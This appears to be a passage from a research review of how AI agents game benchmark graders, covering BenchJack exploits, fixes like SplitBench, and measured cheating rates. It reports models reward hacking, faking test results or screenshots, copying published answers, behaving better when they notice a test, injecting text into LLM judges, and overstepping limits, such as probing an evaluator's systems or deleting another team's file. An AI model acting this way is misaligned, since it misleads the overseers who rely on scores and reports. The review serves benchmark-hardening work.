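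The classes overlap. Wang and colleagues use SWE-bench Verified as an example of a shared environment, but elsewhere say its main fault is trusting the agent's records. The last class rarely breaks a benchmark by itself, but it makes other faults more damaging.

The team also turned the classes into a 30-question checklist for developers. One of its tests is to run an agent that does nothing, the same test that exposed τ-bench. Another is to ask, for each thing the grader reads, what would happen if the agent controlled it.

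### The BenchJack audit

Checking every new benchmark by hand would take too long, so Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an auditing system that directs a coding agent. BenchJack reads a benchmark's code to find where the tested agent's output reaches the grader, then searches for the eight faults. It then writes an exploit, runs it and keeps improving it until the score stops rising.

The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way and can't alter it beforehand. It is also supposed to use only information and actions available to a model during a real test.

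BenchJack reported 219 faults in ten benchmarks. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any task. The table gives the share of tasks that the exploits passed, first on the original benchmark and then after one round of repairs, when BenchJack looked for new exploits.

| Benchmark | Original benchmark | After one round of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6.4% |
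| OSWorld | 100% | 7.9% |
| AgentBench (mixed tasks) | 33.2% | 15.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 100% | 23.4% |
| NetArena (computer networks) | 99.4% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80.0% |
| SkillsBench (coding skills) | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 94.6% |
| MLE-bench | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

The number of faults in a benchmark is a poor guide to how easily it can be gamed. Most faults affected either one task or every task. Dozens of single-task faults might barely change a score, while one fault that affects every task can raise it to 100%. Shared environments and trust in the agent's records caused the most trouble, because they let one exploit work on every task.

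### What was wrong in WebArena and OSWorld

WebArena kept each task's reference answer in a file on the tester's machine. The agent's browser could open local files, so an agent could look up the answer and repeat it. On 335 of the 812 tasks, the grader checks only the text of the answer.

The perfect score on WebArena overstates what a real agent could do. BenchJack ran a script in place of the agent's model. For tasks with an LLM judge, the harness sent questions for the judge to the same address as those for the agent, so the script graded its own answers. For tasks that check the contents of a web page, the exploit supplied a fake site that displayed the required text. An agent with only WebArena's browser couldn't do either. Wang and colleagues seem to have broken their own rule about using only what a model could do, and they don't report how many tasks would have passed without these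 steps.

OSWorld had three main faults:

- One task asks the agent to change the desktop's list of favourite programs. To check it, the grader ran the list as code, outside the virtual machine. An agent that put code in the list could take over the grader and rewrite the scores of all the remaining tasks.
- An agent could pass the 30 impossible tasks just by answering FAIL.
- On roughly 300 tasks, the grader relied on files or command output from the virtual machine, where an agent could plant just enough evidence to pass.

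The third fault is less clear-cut than the others, because an agent that writes the required file with a single command has gamed the grader only if the check requires less than the user asked for. The first fault is clear, since the agent could pass hundreds of tasks without attempting them.

### Talking an LLM judge into a pass

A language model used as a judge can be manipulated by the answer it grades, unlike code that compares two numbers, because it receives its grading instructions and the agent's answer as one piece of text. If the answer tells the judge to mark it correct, the judge may do so. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. WebArena was vulnerable because its prompt didn't mark where the agent's answer began or ended, and one biased verdict decides the whole task.

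Wang and colleagues rated this type of fault among the less severe, partly because its effect depends on which model is the judge. Their experiment doesn't show how often manipulation would change a real judge's verdict, since the WebArena exploit replaced the judge.

The repaired WebArena puts the agent's answer inside tags, removes any closing tag the agent has added, limits the answer's length and requires the LLM judge to give its verdict in a fixed format. The team's checklist also recommends having the judge assess specific claims or actions extracted from a run instead of reading the whole run, and using ordinary code to check its verdicts where possible. WebArena Verified does not use an LLM judge.

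WebJudge doesn't receive the agent's final answer, which removes the most obvious place for an injection. But it still reads screenshots, and an agent that can type into a page or document can make text appear in them.

### Repairs and their side effects

In the repair experiment, a second coding agent received BenchJack's exploit and list of faults and tried to fix the benchmark. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack then attacked the repaired versions and found new exploits. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half in only four of the ten benchmarks.

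Those four went through further rounds. After three, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable after the first round.

The zeros mean that BenchJack had run out of working exploits, and a stronger auditor might find more. A low exploit rate also doesn't by itself show that a repair is good, because a grader that fails every agent can't be exploited. In OSWorld's first round, the repair required an agent to take at least three other actions before declaring a task impossible. A script that waited first could still pass 29 of these tasks, while an honest agent that recognised the problem straight away would now fail. Another repair gave zero to any task whose expected result came from the virtual machine. This stopped agents from altering both the expected result and the result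 compared with it, but it also made those tasks impossible for honest agents to pass. Wang and colleagues report how many tasks remained exploitable after each round, but not how often honest agents succeeded after the same repairs.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) build this check into the process in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, using three agents. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer repairs the grader, and a solver then tries to complete the task honestly. If the solver fails, the software undoes the repair. For KernelBench, the team saved money by replacing the solver with one known solution, and the fixer blocked a legitimate way of writing the code because the known solution didn't use it.

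In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of skipping such checks. They made one round of repairs to 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, based on up to 15 successful attacks per task. With the checks, Claude Opus 5 honestly solved the repaired tasks in 93.8% of attempts. Without them, the repairs blocked more attacks, but the honest success rate was 83.0%.

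### Why a shared environment stays open

Terminal-Bench's repair shows why more careful checking doesn't help when the agent and grader share a container. The original grader read the test results from a terminal window that the agent could also write to. The repaired version ran the tests separately and put their output between secret random markers, so that the agent couldn't forge results from outside the markers. But the agent had full administrator rights in the container, so it could replace the program that runs the tests with one that printed false results between the genuine markers.

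Repairs to other benchmarks failed in similar ways. SWE-bench Verified began rejecting changes to files it listed as risky, so BenchJack put its code in an unlisted file. SkillsBench deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so BenchJack made its files bigger.

Adding another check can't fix this, because the check has to run on programs and files that the agent may already have changed. Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of a successful repair was whether the grader's data came from something outside the agent's control. For example, the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro reads the test output outside the container and stops the agent's code from changing the workspace during tests. BenchJack's new exploits worked on 23% of its tasks, compared with 80% on SWE-bench Verified.

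This also helps explain why WebArena was easier to repair. Its agent works through a browser, while the shop and the forum keep their records on a server, so the agent can't rewrite a database directly. OSWorld falls in between. Its grading code runs outside the virtual machine, but much of the evidence it checks comes from inside, where the agent has been working.

*BenchShield* (2026) tested six isolation measures one at a time and found that running the grader in a separate environment removed most of the exposed exploit routes on four of seven aspects of integrity. Just hiding the grader's files until the agent had finished achieved most of the improvement on one of these aspects, leaks of information to the agent. Blocking network access removed only about 2% of the routes, because nearly all the exploits in the collection were local.

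### Privilege separation

Even in a separate environment, the grader has to run the agent's code to test it, and that code can then interfere with the tests. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, November 2026) introduced SplitBench to deal with this. SplitBench applies privilege separation, an old security principle that gives each part of a system only the access it needs.

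In one coding task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter. SplitBench grades it in four steps:

1. The agent works in its own environment, which SplitBench then shuts down.
2. SplitBench copies the source files that the agent changed into a fresh environment. Changes to test files and to system programs stay behind.
3. A small program runs the agent's version of the language on the test expressions and reports what comes out. This environment contains no expected answers.
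4. A trusted program on the other side of the boundary, called the Oracle, compares the result with "ace".

If the agent's code takes over the third step, it can send the Oracle any value. But reporting that the tests passed has no effect, and the agent has to work out the answer to send "ace".

The team used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, typically for about $10 each. When SplitBench and the original graders graded the same work, they agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader was wrong because it had counted crashed tests as passes.

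Houlamy and colleagues report that the original graders accepted 230 of 429 attacks, which is evidence that those graders are easy to fool. SplitBench accepted none, but this is weaker evidence that it is hard to fool, because the converting agents wrote the attacks and the team admitted a conversion only if SplitBench rejected all of that conversion's attacks.

A better test came afterwards. The team told Claude Opus 5.5 to get passes without solving the tasks, and in half of the attempts also let it read all the grading code except the expected answers. Anthropic's safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. The rest ended as follows:

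| Outcome | Without the grading code | With the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| SplitBench rejected the work | 117 | 126 |
| Passed because the task's own tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed by faking the required feature | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Even when the attacker had the grading code, 75% of the completed attacks failed. Most successful attacks exploited tests that would accept bad work in any environment. In one task the agent had to count the tokens (short pieces of text) in a dataset, but the test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file, so the attacker listed every number below ten million. Privilege separation can't fix this flaw, but a stricter test alone would.

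The team also attacked the original graders. Of the 96 attempts that Anthropic's safeguards didn't affect, 71 passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71. The safeguards intervened in most attempts, so these figures may not be typical, but the comparison is fairly direct because both graders judged the same files.

In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench still relies on the test program's report of whether the agent has broken existing features, because converting thousands of such tests would be expensive. It also can't yet grade tasks that end with a running system instead of a set of files, which rules out many OSWorld tasks. The measured benefits therefore apply to coding, but the principle also applies to other tasks. For example, a web benchmark can read the site's database directly, as BreakingWeb does, and keep the expected answers on a machine that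 the agent's browser can't reach.

### Terminal-Bench's response

According to *every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 received an average of three hours of human review each, and the developers had an adversarial agent try to cheat on every one. They still warned that the benchmark might have flaws.

Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* requires developers to submit the trajectory of every passing run. An LLM judge reads them all, and any run that exploited a loophole scores zero. Developers can challenge the judge's decisions. The review can catch exploits that the maintainers hadn't thought of, but an agent could in principle mislead the judge through what it writes during the run.

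The other fix is to isolate the grader from the agent. Since May 2026, the software that runs Terminal-Bench has been able to grade a task in a separate environment (Harbor, 2026). Developers must list the files to copy across, so this doesn't suit tasks that depend on a program the agent left running. In October, Harbor's developers proposed another tool, which runs the agent's code under a restricted user account, and Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the expected answers stay in the same container, protected only by file permissions, and that each task's author must opt in. Terminal-Bench has also adopted an earlier version of the hacker-fixer loop to audit its tasks.

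As an easy extra safeguard, Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that developers hide random values, called canaries, in places an agent doesn't need to look to do its task. If a canary turns up in an agent's answer, the agent has read something it shouldn't have, and testers can discard the score. A canary beside WebArena's answer files would catch an agent that copied the whole file, but not one that copied only the answer.

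### Agents that never see the grading code

BenchJack reads the grader's source code before it attacks. An agent taking a test normally sees only the task and its environment, so it may never discover a fault that is obvious in the code. The grader for one KernelBench task measured speed relative to a reference program. An attacker that could read the grader's code noticed this and got a huge score by slowing the reference program down. Zhong and colleagues ran 49 attacks on the same task without access to the grader's code, and none found this trick.

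But agents can often find other exploits without it. Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks, giving them only the task descriptions and environments. At least one model succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Zeng and colleagues, whose team included several of the same people, later reported 22% overall and 47 of the 89. Both papers report 3,632 successful attacks, so the increase doesn't seem to come from new attacks, and it is unclear which task count is right.

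Zeng and colleagues also compared attacks with and without the code on the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table shows how often models that were told to cheat succeeded against the original graders, then with the grader in a separate environment, and finally after repeated repairs.

| Attacker | Could read the grading code | Original | Separate environment | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
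| Claude Opus 5 | No | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |

The objection is partly right. Every model did much better with the code, so an audit that uses it will find more than an ordinary agent would. But Opus 5 still cheated successfully in 70% of attempts without the code, compared with only 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that stronger models need the code less.

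Moving the grader to a separate environment more than halved Opus 5's success rate when the model couldn't read the grader's code, but barely changed it when the model could. Relying on secrecy alone is risky because many benchmarks publish their graders, so a model may have seen the code in training or could look it up during any test that allows web access. The repairs depended less on secrecy, and all three models' honest success rates stayed within about two points of where they began.

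All of these attackers had instructions to cheat, unlike ordinary agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show models using BenchJack's exploits in normal tests, and that models might find some of them hard to construct. But agents do sometimes game graders without being told to. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes the company's own model finding solutions in the project history left in SWE-bench Pro's environments.

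Published scores are evidence against agents gaming whole benchmarks. An agent using BenchJack's exploit on the original OSWorld would have passed every task, but the best agent in the benchmark's first tests, in April 2024, passed only about 12%. Gaming on a few tasks is much harder to rule out from a score, because a run that exploited a fault counts as a pass, just like a run that did the work.

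## How often agents game graders, and what counts as gaming

To find out how often agents game graders, researchers have to examine the runs themselves. They also have to decide which runs to count, and the candidates range from harmless to blatant:

- An agent that has to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet runs a script instead of clicking.
- An agent with a research question searches the web.
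- An agent with a hacking puzzle from an old competition searches for the puzzle's name and finds a published solution.
- An agent finds the answer in a configuration file that somebody left in its environment by mistake.
- An agent that has to fix a bug switches off the check that the bug was failing.

The puzzle, the configuration file and the disabled check are real cases that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in the logs of its own tests.

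### Three criteria for gaming

One criterion for gaming is whether the agent broke a rule. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts shortcuts as cheating if they are outside the task's scope or the rules explicitly prohibit them. A second criterion is whether the person who set the task would accept the run after watching it. A third is whether the pass is still evidence of the ability being tested. Hamin and Edelman, who work at CAISI, use this third criterion, defining cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its developers built it.

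| What the agent did | Broke a stated rule? | Acceptable to whoever set the task? | Evidence of the ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled the spreadsheet with a script | No | Yes | Of scripting, but not of using menus |
| Searched the web on a research task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Found the puzzle's published solution | Only if the prompt banned it | Not to a tester | No |
| Read an answer file left by mistake | Only if the prompt banned it | No | No |
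| Switched off the failing check | Often there is no written rule | No | No |

The criteria differ most on published solutions. If the prompt doesn't mention searching, an agent that looks up a puzzle's solution has broken no rule, but its pass isn't evidence that it can hack. Asking who would accept the run doesn't settle whether it counts as gaming, because the task's imaginary user and its tester want different things. In a bug-fixing task, the user would be happy with a fix that somebody else had already published, but the tester wants to know whether the agent can fix bugs.

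*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, by Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), has a harder example. An agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. It submitted the best published design, which has 60 comparisons, and got full marks. Shao and colleagues count this as a misleading score because the agent didn't search for a design itself. But an engineer who needed a sorting network would want the published design, and might not want the agent to try to create a new one.

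Sometimes an agent behaves badly and the score is still accurate. All five models that CAISI checked on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified edited test files on at least one task. The benchmark restores those files before grading, so the edits didn't affect the scores. They still matter to anyone deciding whether to give the agent access to a company's code.

A score can also be misleading when the agent exploited nothing. On a benchmark called WildClawBench, an empty submission got full credit even though the agent hadn't tried any trick. Shao and colleagues therefore record separately whether a score is misleading and whether the agent exploited anything. A pass is gamed if it isn't evidence of the ability and the agent did something to make it misleading, so an empty file that passes by accident is an ordinary false pass.

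The third criterion is the most useful for judging a score, since a published solution spoils the measurement whether or not anyone banned it, but the other two matter more for judging the agent. *Background*, part of the same write-up by NIST, CAISI's parent institute, separates these questions and does not address whether a model should have recognized that its behavior was wrong.

Most of the studies below say "cheating" and include failed attempts, so their rates aren't all rates of gamed passes.

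### Looking up the answers

Poolside, which makes coding models, saw a model in training improve by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%. That score would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had no similar jump.

The tasks in SWE-bench Pro use real projects as they were before the developers fixed a bug. The environments still contained the projects' later history, so agents could find the fix there and copy it. Poolside deleted the later history, but that removed only the easiest way to get the fix. Agents also tried to download the projects from GitHub. When GitHub was blocked, they searched web archives and sites that distribute software packages. Not all of these attempts worked.

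Poolside thinks better benchmark design alone can't solve this, because many tasks need a network connection and searching is a large part of real programming. In one borderline case, an agent working on a graphics task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 found a small published program that solved a similar problem and drew on it without copying it. Poolside declined to call this cheating, since good engineers also relate new problems to solved ones.

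Looking up answers is most damaging when the agent is supposed to work them out. Shao and colleagues used an LLM judge called HackDetect to audit 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. The judge had to cite evidence that a shortcut existed, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the result. Misleading scores were most common on Frontier Science, where agents are supposed to derive answers to research problems. There, 331 of 494 passing runs (67%) had misleading scores, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper scored 0.85 on average, and the others scored 0.40.

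The other rates ranged from 0% to 66.7%. They can't be averaged into a general rate of gaming, because five of the samples contained only runs that had already looked suspicious. The judge also made mistakes. Among 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, it missed 9 of the 38 that copied a source and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine solutions.

Even ordinary question-answering tests have this problem when the agent can search the web. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models finding benchmark answers online, and that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that search agents found the answers to only about 3% of questions. The 15% fall presumably applies to those questions, not the whole test.

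### Dreadnode's audit of 22 models

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode also made one of the largest controlled measurements of cheating. They gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, a collection of puzzles from old hacking competitions. To solve a puzzle, the agent had to break into a vulnerable program or crack a code, then submit a hidden string called a flag. It had a terminal and a web search tool.

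Each model attempted each puzzle once under three different prompts, making 1,518 runs:

- The baseline prompt didn't mention cheating.
- The standard prompt asked the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the system's files.
- The severe prompt listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

An LLM judge read every run. Because it tended to miss things in long runs, a program also searched for telltale commands and phrases. The judge reconsidered any cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Agents could search for a general technique as research, but searching for the competition's name counted as cheating.

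| Prompt | Puzzles passed | Passed without cheating | Passes that involved cheating | Runs with any attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

(The standard row omits Grok 4.20, which stopped without attempting most of the puzzles.)

At baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating. They say cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, because only two of its ten passes were achieved without it.

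Results under the other prompts suggest much less inflation. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 solved nine puzzles cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 had 8 clean passes out of 19 at baseline, but 20 out of 20 under the standard prompt. Both models could evidently solve many of the puzzles they had cheated on. Comparing all passes at baseline (41.5%) with clean passes under the severe prompt (34.4%) gives a better estimate of the inflation, about 7 percentage points.

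Even that estimate may be slightly too high, because the severe prompt could have discouraged some legitimate work. Opus 4.8's clean passes fell from 20 to 14 when the prompt changed from standard to severe, a larger drop than the four puzzles that Kouremetis and colleagues estimate can be due to chance. But any cheating that the audit missed would make the real inflation larger.

### Why earlier audits found so little

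Hamin and Edelman reported cheated solutions in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. Meerkat, a study that Kouremetis and colleagues describe, found them in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. The new figure of 37.1% isn't directly comparable with either, because the three percentages measure different things.

The 0.3% is a share of all runs, including failures. Dreadnode's equivalent is 78 cheated passes in 506 baseline runs, or 15.4%. That is still about fifty times higher, and several other differences could account for it:

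- **What counted.** The earlier audits looked for solutions that agents obtained by cheating. Dreadnode also counted a pass if the agent had searched for the puzzle by name and found nothing useful.
- **Tools.** Dreadnode's agents had a web search tool. The agents in CAISI's logs had to fetch pages with their own commands.
- **Models.** CAISI's logs are from 2025 or earlier. Only o3 and GPT-5, two of the newest models in them, solved puzzles by finding solutions online.
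- **Prompts.** Dreadnode's baseline had no rule against cheating, and other testers' standard prompts may have had one.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Kouremetis and colleagues say earlier work underestimated the problem, but that work mostly measured a rarer behavior in older agents. CAISI also called its figures lower bounds and found that attempts were much more common than successes. For example, every model in its logs had tried to guess a flag at least once, but none had guessed right.

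A cheating rate for GPT-5.4 means little without a description of the task, the tools and the instructions, because the rate varies greatly with the test's design. AISI ran each of five models 475 times, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), and all five attempted to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In Dreadnode's tests, the same model attempted to cheat on 56.5%, 30.4% or 8.7% of the puzzles, depending on the prompt.

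### Telling agents not to cheat

Dreadnode's severe prompt cut cheating attempts by about three quarters. Fourteen models had no cheated passes under it, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had attempted to cheat on 65% of the puzzles at baseline. The other eight each had at least one. In seven runs, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and broke it anyway.

Web searches for solutions fell from 161 runs to 25, while attempts to find the flag in the agent's own system rose from 15 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues suspect that the prompts redirected some agents from one kind of cheating to another, but a rise from 15 runs to 20 could easily be chance. In *Every Model Cheats*, a blog version of the research, Kouremetis (2026) says the prompts caused "backfire effects" in four models. Those could easily be chance too, and Kouremetis and colleagues found no reliable evidence of them in the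 full paper.

Other experiments have had similar results. Poolside added a sentence telling its agent not to use online solutions or copy from the project's history, which reduced cheating but didn't end it. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an experiment on coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, in which stricter instructions lowered cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a 2026 paper on research agents, reports that agents rarely cheated in preliminary tests that explicitly banned it.

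A list of forbidden actions may not prevent exploits its writer didn't foresee. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests this by planting shortcuts in command-line tasks and varying how much the prompt reveals about them. Software can detect when an agent takes a shortcut, so the count doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

Instructions are easy to add, and benchmark developers should probably include them. They make the score cleaner and, as Poolside points out, make it fair to penalise an agent that ignores them. Without a rule, an agent that looks up answers scores higher than one that refrains. But a score obtained with a strict warning doesn't show how the agent behaves for users who don't give one.

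### Can auditors recognise cheating?

All these rates depend on a person or model noticing the cheating. *BenchShield* gave a language model the task description and result for 40 runs, but no grader records. The model missed 65% of the runs in which the agent had gamed the grader and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the others, which is worse than chance. HackDetect did much better, probably in part because it could also examine the submitted files, the scoring rule and the grader's output. The two sets of runs came from different benchmarks, so the comparison is only rough.

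Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't reliable either. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have thought the action was allowed. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI used an LLM monitor to detect cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. AISI staff also review runs by hand before publishing a capability result.

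### Do the newest models cheat less?

In 2025, the evaluator METR found that leading models gamed the grader in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks and in over 30% of runs on a set of research engineering tasks, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. Those models are now obsolete, but the difference shows how much the rate of gaming depends on the choice of tasks.

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their competitors. The claim is based on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. InternetUA's summary of the results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), shows that competing models did badly in some cases.

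| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan averaged results across 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It counted tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, which is bad behaviour but not quite gaming a grader.

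The results therefore measure how readily a model takes an improper shortcut in situations Gray Swan designed, not what share of its passes on OSWorld or SWE-bench are false. Even so, every model faced the same scenarios, and the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be luck.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from a set of tests designed to tempt agents into cheating. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and its Opus 5.5 in about 30%, compared with 4.1% for each in Gray Swan's tests.

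In one environment described in the same post, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, a low cheating rate in a recognisable test may not carry over to ordinary work. Transformer raised the same worry about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is also very good at noticing tests.

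Most of these tests have agents work alone, but agents increasingly work in teams. In experiments with 20,111 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even among those that had seen a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% cheated. These agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which some may have taken as permission. Still, an agent could cheat far more often in a group than tests of it working alone would suggest.

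### How little of this concerns web and desktop tasks

Nearly all the evidence comes from coding, security and research tasks. None of the audits above gives a rate for OSWorld, WebArena or WebVoyager. HackDetect's 15 benchmarks include no desktop benchmark and only one set of web tasks, an internal Tencent test modelled on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online. Shao and colleagues found misleading scores in 3 of the 300 runs of the Tencent test (1%), and none of the three involved a published answer.

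Looking up answers is nonetheless an obvious risk on BrowseComp, because the agent has to search the web anyway. Anthropic has reported that one of its models recognised it was taking this test. A model that knows the name of its test can search for the answers, just as the agents on Cybench searched for the names of old competitions.

The evidence from desktop tasks is mostly anecdotal. In WeaveBench, GPT-5.5 faked screenshots that were supposed to prove it had used the program's menus. That was clearly gaming, but a single case doesn't show how common such gaming is.

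The rates from coding benchmarks probably don't transfer directly to agents that use browsers or desktops. Agents that work only through a browser have fewer ways to reach the grader, and a task like changing a forum post has no published solution to copy. OSWorld is more exposed to gaming because its agents can open a terminal and its successful runs are public. To measure a rate, someone could audit a few hundred passing OSWorld runs using the grader's records. They would first have to decide when using a script instead of the mouse counts as gaming, or the rate would mostly reflect how often agents use scripts.

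### A fault in the benchmark or in the model?

Wang and colleagues, whose BenchJack system broke ten benchmarks, argue that developers must make benchmarks "secure by design". On this view, the benchmark is at fault when an agent games it, because an agent's job is to pass, and a capable agent will eventually read the answer file if that is the easiest way.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) instead places the fault in the model. The models it tested knew that users wouldn't want them to cheat, and they disavowed cheating when asked. METR concluded that they understood the users' goals but weren't pursuing them.

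If benchmarks are at fault, different models should cheat on the same tasks, and closing the loopholes should stop them. There is good evidence for both. In CAISI's tests on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on vulnerable software, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks. They crashed the server by flooding it with data instead of exploiting the particular bug the task called for. HackDetect compared two models on Frontier Science and found similar rates of misleading scores, 65% and 70%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that simple changes to the environments cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, and agents completed as many tasks as before.

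If models are at fault, they should behave differently on the same tasks, and changes in training should alter their behaviour. There is good evidence for this too. Gray Swan's rates range from under 1% to over 60% across models. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and inferred that training accounts for much of the difference. OpenAI changed both its training data and its grading during reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, though those flags cover more than cheating.

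This view also predicts that an agent might look for loopholes where the tester left none. AISI once mistakenly gave a model an impossible task. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. In a milder example, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Their good behaviour on easy tasks may be partly because cheating wasn't worthwhile.

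Unclear instructions are a third possible cause. In Dreadnode's results, the severe prompt removed about three quarters of the attempts, so much of the cheating at baseline may have been agents using a search tool that nobody had told them to avoid. Unclear instructions can't explain the attempts that remained despite a clear rule, especially those in which the agent mentioned the rule first.

To game a grader, an agent needs both an opportunity and a willingness to take it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Better isolation of the test might have stopped them, but it wouldn't have made them safe to use elsewhere.

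If the only goal is an accurate score, closing the loophole is better than training a model not to cheat, because it works for every model and the tester can check it by attacking the benchmark again. Training also makes the trained model's scores more accurate, but it matters most after the benchmark, when the agent works on systems that nobody designed to resist cheating.
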